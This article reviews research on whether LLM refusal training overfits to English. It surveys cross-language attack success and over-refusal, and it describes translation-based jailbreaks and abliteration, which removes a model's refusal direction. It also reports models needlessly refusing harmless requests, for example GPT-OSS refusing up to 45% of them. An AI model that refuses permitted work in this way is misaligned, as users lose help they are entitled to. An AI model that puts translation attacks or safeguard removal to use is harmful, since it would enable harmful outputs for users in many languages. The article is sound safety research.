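# When safety training overfits to English, the dominant language of its data

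## How models learn to refuse, and what overfitting to English would mean

Safety training teaches a language model to decline harmful requests, such as those for bomb-making instructions, while still answering harmless ones. Developers teach this mostly by example, and most of the examples are in English. The models serve people in dozens of languages, and researchers have reported since 2023 that some models refuse harmful requests less reliably outside English. One proposed cause is overfitting, which means fitting a peculiarity of the training data that does not hold elsewhere. Here the peculiarity would be the language, and the model would have learned to refuse harmful requests written in English rather than harmful requests in any language.

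### From raw text to a refusal

A language model reads and writes text in tokens, which are short strings of characters. A separate program, the tokenizer, splits the text, keeping common words whole and breaking rare ones into fragments. *Tutoring Large Language Models to be Domain-adaptive, Precise and Safe* (2026) lists early tokenizers among the major obstacles to multilingual safety, because their designers did not account for the range of word forms and scripts in the world's languages. A tokenizer may split a Latvian noun with a case ending into several tokens but keep the English noun as one.

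In pretraining, the first stage of training, a model processes a vast body of text, much of it from the web, and adjusts its parameters (the billions of numbers that determine its output) to better predict each next token. English dominates this text. Few developers publish the exact share, so Takase and Honda (2026), in *Toward LLMs Beyond English-Centric Development*, estimated it by having each model generate 100,000 stretches of random text and running a language identifier on them. English made up 92.3% of the output for Meta's Llama 3.1, 74.9% for Google's Gemma 3 and 73.4% for Alibaba's Qwen 3, where nearly all the rest was Chinese. In Common Crawl, a large public archive of web pages, the English share is only 43.0%. Russian is second in Common Crawl at 9.8%, but makes up only 0.4% in the Llama 3.1 estimate. To check the method, Takase and Honda compared their estimates for Llama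 2 with the shares its developer had reported (89.7% English) and found rank correlations of 0.77 and 0.80 for two sizes of the model. Because these correlations compare rankings, they support the order of the languages more than the exact percentages.

A pretrained model continues text, and nothing in its training has rewarded it for declining to. In the next stage, supervised fine-tuning, the developer pairs requests with good answers, and the model learns to reproduce the answers. If the request is for a bomb recipe, the good answer is a refusal. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI fine-tuned InstructGPT, an early instruction-following model, in this way. The company hired 40 contractors and used about 13,000 training prompts at this stage, most of them in English.

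Preference training then refines the model using comparisons between answers. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people see several answers to one prompt and mark which they prefer. A second model, the reward model, learns from these marks to give each answer a score *s*. It models the probability that a person prefers answer A to answer B as σ(*s*(A) − *s*(B)), where the logistic function σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. The language model then answers further prompts, and training moves it towards high-scoring answers, with a penalty for drifting far from the fine-tuned model it started as.

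Direct preference optimisation (DPO), which Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues introduced in *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023), reaches the same goal without a separate reward model. Each training example has a prompt *x*, a chosen answer *c* and a rejected answer *r*. In safety data, *x* is a harmful request, *c* a refusal and *r* a harmful answer. Training lowers this quantity:

loss = −log σ( β · [ log( π(c|x) / π₀(c|x) ) − log( π(r|x) / π₀(r|x) ) ] )

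Here π is the probability the model in training gives an answer, π₀ is the probability it gave that answer before this stage, and β sets how closely the model must stay to its starting point. Lowering the loss raises the probability of the refusal relative to the harmful answer. Pairs that the model still ranks in the wrong order produce the largest updates.

None of these procedures refers to the language of a request. An update on an English pair changes the parameters to favour that refusal to that English request. The model uses the same parameters for Latvian requests, but if the training set contains none, no example trains the model to refuse them and no penalty limits how its behaviour on them changes. Any change in its responses to Latvian requests is then a side effect of training on English.

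### Where safety data enters, and how much of it is English

Safety data can enter at both of the later stages. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) describes how Meta used two kinds of safety prompt in both supervised fine-tuning and DPO. Adversarial prompts try to draw out harmful content. Borderline prompts look similar but deserve a helpful answer, and including them keeps the model from refusing everything that sounds dangerous. Meta also collected safety data for each supported language because it had concluded that English safety knowledge "does not readily transfer" to other languages.

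The training part of WildGuardMix, an open dataset introduced in *WildGuard* (2024), has 86,759 items: 48,783 prompts on their own and 37,976 prompts with responses. They include plain and adversarial wording, harmful and harmless requests, and both refusals and compliant answers. *How I Aligned Your Model* (Neuwinger, Yukhymenko and Schlag, 2026) uses some of the prompts as raw material for a multilingual dataset and describes those prompts as English.

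WildGuardMix is one of three safety sets in the data mix of Olmo 3, a model from the Allen Institute for AI whose training data are public. According to *Olmo 3* (2025), the three sets supply 110,295 of the 2,152,112 prompts for supervised fine-tuning, about 5%, and 26,671 of the 259,922 prompts for DPO, about 10%. The mix also has 99,987 fine-tuning prompts from Aya, a multilingual collection, which the paper lists as a separate category. As far as that listing shows, the examples that teach the model to refuse are separate from those that teach it other languages.

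The standard count of public safety datasets by language comes from *SafetyPrompts* (Röttger, Pernisi and colleagues, 2024), a review of 144 open datasets published up to December 2024. Of these, 113 (78.5%) are in English only, ten are in Chinese only, five cover one other language each, and 16 combine English with further languages. The count is limited evidence about training, because researchers built 112 of the datasets for evaluation and only six specifically as examples of good behaviour to train on, and the review does not cover the private data of large developers.

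For *The State of Multilingual LLM Safety Research*, Yong, Ermis and colleagues (2025) collected nearly 300 publications from 2020 to 2024 at the venues of the Association for Computational Linguistics, the main society for language technology research. They discarded 28% as off topic. Papers on English outnumbered those on Chinese, the next most studied language, by almost ten to one. Half of the English-only papers do not name the language studied. The team also examined 24 leading chat models with published reports. Of these, 20 supported a wide range of languages, and the reports for five described safety training and adversarial testing in several languages. This evidence is also indirect, since a developer may do such work without reporting it.

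Smaller projects often have no choice but to use English data. The developers of the Estonian model in *EstLLM* (2026) found no preference dataset in Estonian and ran DPO on an English one. More multilingual data is starting to become available. In *Multilingual Refusal Alignment for Safer Large Language Models*, Krasnodębska, Kusa and Lipani (2026) released RefusEU, which has over 4,000 triples of harmful question, refusal and harmful answer in each of 12 European languages. Neuwinger and colleagues released training prompts in 44 languages.

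### Two rules that fit the same data

Suppose a developer has 2,000 examples in English: 1,000 harmful requests with refusals and 1,000 harmless requests with ordinary answers. The developer hopes the model will learn "refuse if the request is harmful", but "refuse if the request is harmful and in English" also gives the right output on all 2,000 examples. Testing on held-out examples, the usual check for overfitting, won't show which rule the model learned, because those examples are in English too.

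Now the developer adds fifty harmful requests in Latvian, each with a refusal. All fifty fit the general rule and contradict the English-specific rule, so training now favours the general rule. But a third rule also fits the data, which is to refuse harmful requests in English and all requests in Latvian. To exclude it, the developer must also add harmless Latvian requests with ordinary answers.

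| Rule | 1,000 harmful, English | 1,000 harmless, English | 50 harmful, Latvian | 50 harmless, Latvian |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refuse if harmful | refuses | answers | refuses | answers |
| Refuse if harmful and in English | refuses | answers | answers | answers |
| Refuse if harmful and in English, or if in Latvian | refuses | answers | refuses | refuses |

Even the full set of 2,100 examples leaves Swahili open, since "refuse if harmful and in English or Latvian" fits every one of them.

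What a model learns from English safety training depends on how similarly it already represents English and, say, Latvian. Each layer turns a request into a long list of numbers, called its representation. If an English and a Latvian request for the same poison recipe produce nearly the same numbers, an update that makes the model refuse one will make it refuse the other, so a rule of refusing only English requests is hard to learn even from purely English data. If the numbers differ widely, English training may barely change how the model responds to the Latvian request. *The Illusion of Cross-Lingual Safety in Low-Resource Languages* (2026) frames this as the question of whether English safety training produces a "universal, language-agnostic harm manifold", a shared region of the model's internal space for harmful requests in any language.

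Dependence on English can also arise less directly. A model may refuse in response to certain English words (refusal triggers), or safety training may have changed little beyond the first few tokens of its answers (shallow alignment).

### What researchers count

The attack success rate is the share of harmful requests that receive a harmful answer. The compliance rate is the share that the model does not refuse, even if its answer is useless. If a model receives 100 harmful requests in Latvian, refuses 60, answers 25 with irrelevant or garbled text, and answers 15 with real instructions, its compliance rate is 40% and its attack success rate is 15%. A headline about "unsafe answers in Latvian" could use either figure.

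Neither rate means much without the over-refusal rate, the share of harmless requests that the model refuses. A model that refuses every request has an attack success rate of zero but is useless. Meta tracks this trade-off for Llama 3 with a violation rate and a false refusal rate. Some studies also measure language consistency, the share of answers in the language of the request. A separate model called a guard usually does the scoring by labeling requests or answers as safe or unsafe.

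Studies sort languages by resource level, meaning how much text and tooling exists for training in them. Bengali usually counts as low-resource even though it is one of the most widely spoken languages in the world. The labels also vary between papers. *Multilingual Safety Alignment via Self-Distillation* (2026) uses a common three-way grouping in which English, Chinese, Italian and Vietnamese are high-resource; Arabic, Korean and Thai are medium; and Bengali, Swahili and Javanese are low. Krasnodębska and colleagues study only European languages and call Polish, Czech and Latvian low-resource. Averages over "low-resource languages" in two studies may therefore cover entirely different languages.

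### Other explanations for a gap between languages

*LLM Safety Alignment in Low-Resource Languages* (Lemofouet, Uzor and colleagues, 2026) reviews 50 studies and attributes weaker safety in these languages to uneven pretraining coverage, too little preference data in those languages, poor transfer of safety representations, and evaluation that ignores culture. These causes can all operate together, and only some would count as overfitting to English. Telling them apart requires predicting how the results would differ under each one.

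The hardest pair to tell apart is a refusal rule tied to English and a general rule that fails because the model does not recognise harm in the other language. Suppose the model computes a refusal score for each request and refuses above 5, and that in English harmful requests score 8 and harmless ones 2. Under the English-specific rule, Latvian requests might score 4 and −2. Harm still adds six points, but without the four points that English contributes, harmful requests fall below the threshold. Under failed recognition, they might score 3 and 2. Harmless requests score the same as in English, but harm adds only one point instead of six. In both cases the model answers the harmful Latvian requests, so a refusal rate cannot distinguish them.

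Measurements inside the model could help distinguish a refusal rule tied to English from a failure to recognise harmful requests in Latvian. If the rule is tied to English, a simple classifier that reads the model's internal states should still separate harmful from harmless Latvian requests. A modest number of Latvian safety examples should then be enough to repair the behaviour, and a lower threshold for Latvian, say 3, would catch harmful requests without catching many harmless ones. If recognition has failed, the classifier will struggle too, and a lower threshold will mostly catch harmless requests along with the harmful ones. More Latvian text in pretraining would be the likelier remedy. *Low-Resource Safety Failures Are Action Failures, Not Representation Failures* (2026) describes the choice as one between a missing representation of harmfulness and "a failure to act on one that is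 present". *Is Refusal Direction Universal across Low-Resourced Languages?* (2026) gives the recognition explanation, that harmful and harmless prompts are often poorly separated in the internal states for languages other than English.

A model may also understand the language too poorly either to refuse a harmful request or to answer it well. Its compliance rate would then be high but its attack success rate much lower, and it would also answer harmless requests in that language poorly. Meta's testers saw something similar when they attacked Llama 3 in lower-resource languages. The answers were often poor, which limited their use to an attacker.

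What counts as harmful varies between cultures. Yong and colleagues explain that in South-East Asia, "banana" can be an insult for people of Asian descent who have supposedly taken on Western values. Neuwinger and colleagues give the examples of a local extremist movement, a historical atrocity and a slur particular to one community. If missing cultural knowledge is the cause, a model should do well on literal translations of English test prompts and badly on prompts with local references. It should also fail when someone asks about the same local matter in English, which the English-specific rule does not predict. A model may also refuse a harmless request because it knows only the literal meaning of a word. Yong and colleagues cite a Chinese word, literally a vulgar term for the penis, that speakers also use to praise a talented person.

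Finally, the gap may lie partly in the measurement. *S-Eval* (2024), a safety benchmark, extended its test to French and Korean by machine-translating the prompts, then translated the models' answers into English for scoring. Mistranslating a prompt can make a harmful request harmless or meaningless, and mistranslating an answer can change what is scored. Neuwinger and colleagues therefore require fluent prompts, so that a test measures safety and not translation quality. If mistranslation explains a gap, the gap should shrink when native speakers write the prompts and judge the answers. The labels on prompts can also be wrong. Neuwinger and colleagues asked safety experts who were native or fluent speakers to review their data, and in 600 judgments across 11 languages, the experts agreed with 91% of the "harmful" labels but only 65% of the "benign" ones. A model that refuses one of the disputed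 "benign" prompts is scored as over-cautious, even though a human expert did not consider the prompt benign either.

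## Refusal rates of released models across languages

The most direct way to look for English-specific refusal is to send the same harmful requests to a finished model in many languages and count the harmful answers. Early results showed large differences. Lemofouet and colleagues recount that in 2023 Yong and co-workers translated harmful English prompts and tested them on GPT-4, then OpenAI's strongest model. The prompts succeeded 79% of the time in low-resource languages and less than 15% of the time in high-resource ones. In 2024 Deng and co-workers found harmful content about three times as likely in low-resource languages as in high-resource ones. Krasnodębska and colleagues describe another early study, by Kanepajs and co-workers (2024), in which attacks on GPT-4o and Mistral Large 2 were tested in the 24 official languages of the European Union and tended to succeed more often in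 those with fewer resources.

Results vary much more among newer models. In some the gap has almost vanished, in others it is still large, and one gives harmful answers more often in English than it does on average for translated prompts. The recent surveys below test only open-weight models, so their results may not hold for the closed models of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google.

### Eight open models in up to 60 languages

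Neuwinger and colleagues published the broadest of these surveys in October 2026. Models often refuse to translate harmful text, so the team first had a language model replace the dangerous words in 200 requests from HarmBench, a standard English test set, with labelled slots, such as one for an illicit substance. The model then translated the requests, wrote two paraphrases of each, and filled the slots in the target language about five times for each wording. This produced about 174,000 requests in 60 languages for each tested model to answer. For a second test, the team did the same in 44 languages with 500 held-out prompts from WildGuardMix, which are longer and many of which wrap the request in fiction or role-play. A guard model then judged whether each answer was harmful.

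The table gives attack success rates in percent. The English columns use English requests that went through the same rewriting as the translations.

| Model | HarmBench, English | HarmBench, translated | WildGuardMix, English | WildGuardMix, translated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.5 |
| Apertus-v1.5-8B | 0.3 | 1.9 | 2.0 | 2.8 |
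| Gemma-4-31B | 6.0 | 4.2 | 1.6 | 3.2 |
| Apertus-8B | 6.8 | 10.1 | 6.3 | 10.5 |
| Apertus-70B | 5.3 | 13.0 | 4.3 | 14.2 |
| Olmo-3.1-32B | 0.2 | 13.7 | 4.1 | 10.7 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 8.0 | 5.3 | 11.9 | 5.6 |

Olmo has the clearest gap. On HarmBench, it almost never gives harmful answers in English but does so 13.7% of the time in translation. A smaller model from the same family, Olmo-3-7B, goes from 1.3% in English to an average of 21.5% over all languages. The two older Apertus models, from a Swiss project that publishes its training data, also do worse in translation on both tests. Qwen3.5 and GPT-OSS, an open model from OpenAI, average below 1% throughout. Gemma's gap changes direction between the tests, and Llama does worse in English on both.

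The measured size of these gaps depends on the English baseline. The paper's main results compare translations with the original English prompts, before any rewriting. On that basis, Llama's rate falls from 13.0% in English to 5.3% in translation on HarmBench, and on WildGuardMix the translations break Olmo, Gemma and the two older Apertus models 2.4 to 4.4 times as often as the originals. But rewriting without translation also lowered Llama's English rate from 13.0% to 8.0% on HarmBench and raised it from 6.7% to 11.9% on WildGuardMix. Measured against the rewritten English prompts, the ratios for the other four models shrink to between 1.7 and 3.3, so rewriting accounts for some, but not all, of their published gaps.

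The averages also hide large differences between languages. Olmo gives harmful answers to only 2.4% of HarmBench requests in French, 2.5% in Spanish and 3.0% in Chinese, but to 24.4% in Greek, 25.1% in Bengali and 25.8% in Albanian. Llama looks safer in translation on average because it does very well in many European languages, such as Dutch (0.4%) and Swedish (0.9%). But it does worse than in English in 15 of the other 59 languages, including Japanese (14.5%), Nepali (15.7%) and Yoruba (16.0%).

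A low average also does not mean that a model is hard to break for someone who keeps trying. Each HarmBench request has roughly 870 versions across languages, wordings and fills. Olmo, Llama and Apertus-70B each broke on at least one version of every request they had refused in its original form. GPT-OSS did so on 74% of the requests and Qwen3.5 on 42%.

The evidence here gives little support to one rival explanation, missing cultural knowledge. Neuwinger and colleagues also made versions of the requests that refer to local groups, institutions and events. Attacks succeeded less often with these than with plain translations in five of seven models on HarmBench and six of seven on WildGuardMix. In a smaller check that kept the wording fixed and changed only the filled-in terms, attacks on Olmo and Apertus-8B succeeded about equally often with local and generic terms. But the requests that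 succeeded were not the same, so local references still reveal failures that translation misses.

The grading is a weak point. The guard, GPT-OSS-Safeguard-120B, belongs to the same family as one of the tested models, and another tested model, Gemma-4-31B, wrote the translations. When the team had two other models regrade a sample of answers, agreement on which were harmful was only moderate. Regrading with one of them, Llama Guard, changed Apertus-8B's HarmBench result from 4.1 points worse in translation to 1.6 points better. Differences of a few points therefore deserve little weight. Olmo's HarmBench gap is much larger, although the regraded sample did not include Olmo.

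### Harmless requests show a shift in caution

A model that had learned to refuse mainly in English might also refuse too many harmless requests in English. The survey can test this because each harmful template has a harmless version, which replaces the dangerous term with an innocent one, such as a prop knife. On HarmBench, seven of the eight models refused more of these harmless requests in English than on average across all languages. Olmo refused 11.7% in English and 4.6% on average, and Apertus-70B refused 15.2% and 5.3%. Llama was the exception, refusing 0.7% in English and 7.7% on average.

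The pattern was weaker on WildGuardMix. Five models refused more harmless requests in English than in other languages, and Apertus-70B had the widest gap, at 41.4% in English against 7.5% in the others. Qwen3.5, GPT-OSS and Llama refused less often in English, by margins from small to large. Over-refusal is often higher in English, but for some models the direction of the gap depends on the test set.

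The two error rates are more informative together. The next table shows the percentage of harmful HarmBench requests that received a harmful answer and the percentage of harmless requests that the model refused, for seven languages that show the range.

| Language | Olmo: harmful answers | Olmo: harmless refused | Llama: harmful answers | Llama: harmless refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 0.2 | 11.7 | 8.0 | 0.7 |
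| French | 2.4 | 11.3 | 1.4 | 9.6 |
| Dutch | 6.6 | 3.9 | 0.4 | 27.8 |
| Latvian | 23.8 | 2.0 | 3.4 | 10.8 |
| Greek | 24.4 | 1.3 | 10.2 | 2.9 |
| Japanese | 9.7 | 8.4 | 14.5 | 0.7 |
| Yoruba | 16.8 | 1.7 | 16.0 | 0.3 |

In both models, languages with fewer harmful answers tend to have more needless refusals. The language seems to change how readily the model refuses in general, much as English added points to the refusal score in the earlier example. Olmo is most cautious in English and a few other large languages. Llama is most cautious in Dutch and some neighbouring languages, and rather permissive in English.

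A failure to recognise harm would also produce Olmo's pattern. The harmless requests are designed to sound dangerous, so a model that fails to detect the alarming words in Greek will answer both the harmful and the harmless requests, and both rates would move as they do in the table. Llama's results are harder to explain this way. If it recognised harm less well in Dutch than in English, it should answer more harmful requests in Dutch, but it answers far fewer. Its threshold for refusing must differ between the two languages.

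Labelling errors do not explain this either. The dataset's human reviewers accepted 79 of 80 labels in English but only 22 of 40 in Greek and 24 of 40 in Croatian. Disputed "harmless" labels inflate over-refusal outside English, so the other seven models' higher rates in English are more convincing. These labels could also inflate Llama's rates outside English, but Gemma, Qwen3.5 and Olmo each refused less than 4% of the same harmless Dutch requests, while Llama refused 27.8%.

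If most of the borderline prompts that Meta used to curb over-refusal were in English, the training may have reduced Llama's refusals mainly in English. That would also be overfitting to English, but to the harmless prompts in the safety data, and it would make the model less safe in English. This is a guess, because the training data are not public.

Attacks on GPT-OSS almost never succeed, but the model also refused 31.8% of the harmless requests on HarmBench and 45.1% on WildGuardMix. The WildGuardMix figure covers only 76% of the requests, because the model ran out of tokens while still reasoning on the rest. Qwen3.5 comes closest to being both safe and helpful. It refused 3.5% of harmless requests on HarmBench, but 17.0% on WildGuardMix and 31.1% when harmless requests were wrapped in the kind of text attackers use to get around refusals.

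### Smaller models and languages with fewer resources

Other surveys test somewhat older and smaller models and find larger gaps. Krasnodębska and colleagues sent 1,400 harmful requests in each of 12 European languages to seven released models. Llama-3.1-8B gave harmful answers to less than 1% of the English requests and 34.6% of the Latvian ones. For Qwen2.5-7B, the rates were 6.7% in English and 23.4% in Slovenian. Larger models from the same families varied less across languages, with Llama-3.1-70B below 10% in every language and Qwen2.5-14B at or below 5.1%. In the newer survey, however, Apertus-70B has a wider gap between English and translated requests than the smaller Apertus-8B.

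A model can also be unsafe across languages, including English. Mistral-Nemo gave harmful answers to 37.6% of the English requests, slightly above its rates in Polish and Czech and over three times its rate in German. Such a model has little English safety behaviour that could fail to transfer to other languages.

In *Refusal Direction is Universal Across Safety-Aligned Languages*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025) used Google Translate to translate 572 harmful English prompts into 13 languages, including non-European ones. They translated the answers back into English and used a guard model to classify each one as a refusal or not. The table gives compliance rates in percent for some of the languages.

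| Model | English | German | Chinese | Thai | Korean | Yoruba |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.9 | 3.5 | 11.9 | 10.0 | 29.2 | 82.9 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 9.6 | 13.5 | 14.9 | 21.0 | 23.4 | 74.0 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 0.4 | 1.4 | 3.1 | 4.5 | 7.9 | 56.6 |

All three models refuse most requests in most languages but fail badly in Yoruba, the only one of the 14 that is clearly low-resource. *Is Refusal Direction Universal across Low-Resourced Languages?* extends the same test to three more low-resource languages, using Qwen2.5-14B. The model complied with 4.9% of requests in English, 24.7% in Belarusian, 61.5% in Yoruba, 87.9% in Bashkir and 92.0% in Tajik.

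These five languages rank in the same order on a common 0-to-5 scale of language resources. English scores 5, Belarusian 3, Yoruba 2, and Bashkir and Tajik 1. The number of speakers does not predict refusal rates. Yoruba has 47 million native speakers and Belarusian about 5 million, yet the model refuses far more often in Belarusian.

A survey's conclusions can depend on which languages it tests. Across 12 European languages, Qwen2.5-14B looks almost equally resistant to attacks, which succeed between 1.1% and 5.1% of the time. In another survey, the same model hardly refuses at all in Tajik. The two surveys use different prompts and measures, but this is unlikely to explain such a large gap.

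The size of the gap also depends on the choice of prompts. Llama-3.1-8B appears in three of the surveys, and its gap is very large in some of the European languages and large in Korean and Yoruba. In the survey by Neuwinger and colleagues, the gap is moderate on HarmBench, where attack success rises from 9.9% in English to an average of 15.9%, and absent on WildGuardMix (10.7% against 10.5%). The longer WildGuardMix prompts already succeed fairly often in English, so translating them may add less.

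### What models do instead of refusing properly

A model that doesn't refuse a harmful request may give usable instructions, but compliance rates can overstate how often this happens. For Belarusian, *Is Refusal Direction Universal across Low-Resourced Languages?* reports a compliance rate of 24% and an attack success rate of 16%, so about a third of the requests that were not refused produced nothing harmful. The compliance rates above 80% in Yoruba, Bashkir and Tajik show that refusal has broken down, but not how often an attacker would get usable instructions.

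Neuwinger and colleagues found models repeating the same text in a loop, echoing the prompt or returning nothing instead of answering. Apertus-70B looped on most Amharic prompts in the WildGuardMix test. The team left such outputs out of the scores, which removed about 15% of the responses of the two older Apertus models but under 1% of Olmo's. When a model often breaks down in a language, its rate for that language describes only the prompts it could handle. Lemofouet and colleagues cite a consistent finding by Shen and co-workers (2024) that models are less safe and follow instructions less reliably in languages with fewer resources.

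A model can also refuse in the wrong language. Krasnodębska and colleagues found that GPT-OSS-20B answered harmful requests in almost every language with the same English sentence, "I'm sorry, but I can't help with that." It replied in the language of the request in under 1% of cases for German, 4.8% for French and 23.6% for Czech, the highest rate outside English. Its attack success rate never exceeded 2%. The Mistral models also sometimes answered requests in low-resource languages in English, while the Llama and Qwen models usually kept to the user's language.

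English safety training might teach a model both when to refuse and how to word the refusal. In GPT-OSS, the decision to refuse works in all 12 languages, but the wording, a stock sentence, is tied to English. The model has not simply learned to refuse anything foreign. In the survey by Neuwinger and colleagues, it refused a smaller share of the harmless requests on HarmBench in Latvian (27.6%) than in English (36.3%). A Latvian who reads no English still cannot understand the refusal, a problem that attack success rates do not measure.

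Refusal tests can also miss harm in answers to ordinary questions. Lemofouet and colleagues describe work by Inuwa-Dutse (2025) in which GPT-OSS-20B gave unsafe advice in Hausa, including recommending toxic products. On HarmBench requests translated into Hausa, the same model gave harmful answers only 0.5% of the time. A model can reliably refuse dangerous requests in a language and still give unsafe answers to ordinary questions because it lacks the relevant knowledge.

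### Whether Chinese-developed models refuse best in Chinese

Wang and colleagues found that Qwen2.5-7B, a model from the Chinese company Alibaba, complied with 14.9% of harmful requests in Chinese and 9.6% in English. It also complied less often in German, Spanish, French, Italian, Polish and Russian than in Chinese. The evidence on Chinese models does not support the idea that refusal simply follows the developer's main language, but it covers only Qwen models.

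For the newer Qwen3.5-27B, attack success rates are too low in every language to support a ranking. On HarmBench they are 0.4% in Chinese and 0.3% in English, and on WildGuardMix 0.2% and 0.3%. Chinese had the highest over-refusal rate of any language on HarmBench, where the model refused 8.8% of harmless requests, but the lowest on WildGuardMix, where it refused 12.1%.

A possible reason is that English also dominated the pretraining text of Qwen3, an intermediate generation, by Takase and Honda's estimate. Qwen's Chinese developer may also use a lot of English safety data, but the training data are not public, so it is unclear whether Qwen2.5's advantage in English comes from its safety examples or from pretraining.

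### Why these surveys cannot isolate the cause

Of the eight models in the survey by Neuwinger and colleagues, only Olmo and the three Apertus models have public training data. Outsiders can download Qwen3.5, Gemma 4, GPT-OSS and Llama 3.3 but cannot look up how many of the refusal examples used to train them were in Greek or Yoruba. If one of these four models is equally safe in 60 languages, outsiders cannot tell whether its developer used safety data in many languages or its English training transferred well.

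Olmo comes closest to a test of overfitting to English, because its data are public and the listed safety sets are separate from its multilingual examples. It also has one of the largest gaps in refusal rates, as expected from overfitting. But a language with few safety examples usually has little pretraining text too. Olmo may answer harmful requests in Albanian because it was never trained on Albanian refusals, because its comprehension of Albanian is poor, or both. The steady decline in Qwen2.5-14B from English through Belarusian to Tajik could have the same causes, since both kinds of data probably become scarcer in that order.

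Olmo and Qwen3.5 differ in pretraining text, safety data and training methods, so any of these could explain why one has a gap in refusal rates between languages and the other does not. To separate the causes, researchers have to start from a single pretrained model and change only the languages of its safety data.

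## Training on safety data in one language only

Krasnodębska and colleagues came close to such an experiment with RefusEU, their set of harmful questions in 12 European languages. They trained copies of the same model on different selections of these languages and tested every copy in all 12. But they started from versions of Llama 3.1 8B and 70B that Meta had already safety-trained and other developers had then modified to remove the refusals, rather than from freshly pretrained models.

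The removal method, called abliteration, finds the refusal direction by taking the difference between the model's average internal state on harmful instructions and its average on harmless ones. Once a developer erases that direction from the parameters, the model answers most of the requests it used to decline. On the RefusEU test, the two abliterated models gave harmful answers 59.4% and 67.9% of the time, compared with 10.3% and 3.0% for Meta's originals.

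### Four mixes of languages

The team retrained the models with DPO on 2,889 RefusEU examples per language. Language models wrote the questions directly in each language, covering 14 kinds of harm and ten styles of attack, such as using youth slang or posing as a scientific authority. The team tested the retrained models on the same held-out questions it had used in its survey of released models. Two guard models judged the answers, and GPT-4o-mini decided the cases where they disagreed.

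The first mix had only English. The second had the six languages that the team calls high-resource: English, German, Italian, French, Spanish and Portuguese. The third had every language except English, and the balanced mix had all 12. The table gives mean attack success rates in percent. Its low-resource columns cover Polish, Czech, Slovak, Slovenian, Lithuanian and Latvian.

| Model or training mix | Examples | 8B, high-resource | 8B, low-resource | 8B, all | 70B, high-resource | 70B, low-resource | 70B, all |
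|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meta's original | – | 2.0 | 18.5 | 10.3 | 1.6 | 4.4 | 3.0 |
| Abliterated | – | 59.8 | 59.0 | 59.4 | 67.2 | 68.7 | 67.9 |
| English only | 2,889 | 1.8 | 3.3 | 2.5 | 1.2 | 9.1 | 5.1 |
| High-resource only | 17,334 | 2.6 | 3.9 | 3.2 | 0.6 | 5.2 | 2.9 |
| All except English | 31,779 | 1.4 | 2.9 | 2.1 | 1.2 | 2.9 | 2.0 |
| Balanced | 34,668 | 1.1 | 6.0 | 3.5 | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.5 |

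The 70B model's results are consistent with overfitting to English. After English-only training, it gave harmful answers to 0.05% of English requests, 13.5% of Slovak requests and 19.8% of Slovenian requests. In Slovak and Slovenian it was less safe than Meta's original model, which had rates of 2.4% and 7.4%. Training on the balanced mix brought both rates below 1.5%.

The 8B model does not fit this account. Its mean rate was 2.5% after English-only training and 3.5% after training on the balanced mix. Even in Latvian, where the balanced mix had 2,889 examples and the English mix had none, the English-only model did better, at 6.2% against 8.9%. In the paper's table, the balanced mix has the highest 8B mean of the four mixes and the lowest rate only in the high-resource languages, although Krasnodębska and colleagues write that it gave the lowest rates for both model sizes. Their conclusion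 that training in English alone is "insufficient to ensure cross-lingual safety" therefore rests mainly on the 70B model. The 8B means are also close together, and the paper gives one result per mix, without repeated runs to show how much the results vary by chance.

The balanced mix also has twelve times as many examples as the English one, so the 70B model may have improved because it was trained on more safety data, whatever the language. A clean comparison would need either about 35,000 English examples or 2,889 examples spread over the 12 languages at about 240 each, but the team trained on neither.

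For the 70B model, going from English alone to the high-resource mix of six large languages multiplied the data by six and lowered the mean rate in the low-resource languages from 9.1% to 5.2%. Adding the low-resource languages themselves only doubled the data, but the rate fell to 0.8%. Examples in those languages seem to have helped more than their number alone would explain.

Removing English from the balanced mix cuts the data by only 8%, so the difference in dataset size hardly affects the comparison. The 70B model's mean rate rose from 0.5% to 2.0%. Its English rate rose from 0% to 2.4%, still far below the abliterated model's 81.1%, so refusal also transfers into English from other languages. The largest rise was in Polish, from 0.6% to 8.3%, although the Polish examples were the same in both mixes. English examples may help the model refuse in Polish, or the rise may be due to chance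 in a single run.

### One training language at a time

Krasnodębska and colleagues also trained the 8B model on each of the 12 languages separately. Every run used 2,889 examples, so dataset size does not confound this comparison. The table shows the results, and its last column gives language consistency averaged over all 12 test languages.

| Training language | Attack success in that language (%) | Mean attack success in the other 11 (%) | Language consistency (%) |
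|---|---|---|---|
| English | 0.9 | 2.7 | 68 |
| French | 1.1 | 3.7 | 50 |
| German | 1.2 | 6.2 | 44 |
| Polish | 3.4 | 8.6 | 62 |
| Czech | 1.2 | 8.9 | 59 |
| Spanish | 0.8 | 8.9 | 63 |
| Italian | 4.7 | 11.4 | 89 |
| Slovenian | 1.6 | 11.6 | 63 |
| Slovak | 5.0 | 11.7 | 65 |
| Portuguese | 4.9 | 12.1 | 85 |
| Lithuanian | 5.0 | 16.0 | 44 |
| Latvian | 8.1 | 22.0 | 60 |

Safety training in one language carried over at least partly to every other language tested. In all 132 pairings of a training language with a different test language, the attack success rate was lower than the abliterated model's. The smallest relative reduction was about a third, in German after training on Slovenian.

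Training on English data worked best. The English-trained model averaged 2.5% harmful answers across all 12 languages, compared with 20.8% for the Latvian-trained model. The Latvian-trained model gave harmful answers to 8.1% of the Latvian requests but 35.0% of the English ones. In seven of the 11 languages other than English, the English-trained model was safer than the model trained on that language. In Portuguese, for example, the rate of harmful answers was 0.4% after English training and 4.9% after Portuguese training.

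All 12 models overfit to their training language, if overfitting means doing worse in every other language. Measured in percentage points, the English-trained model overfits least. Its average failure rate in other languages is under two points higher than in English, while the gap for the Latvian-trained model is almost 14 points. But both models fail nearly three times as often outside their training language. The Latvian gap is larger in points because that model learned less from its training and fails more often even in Latvian. By ratio, the Spanish-trained model is the most language-specific, failing about 11 times as often outside Spanish as in it, although such ratios are unstable when the failure rate in the training language is below 1%.

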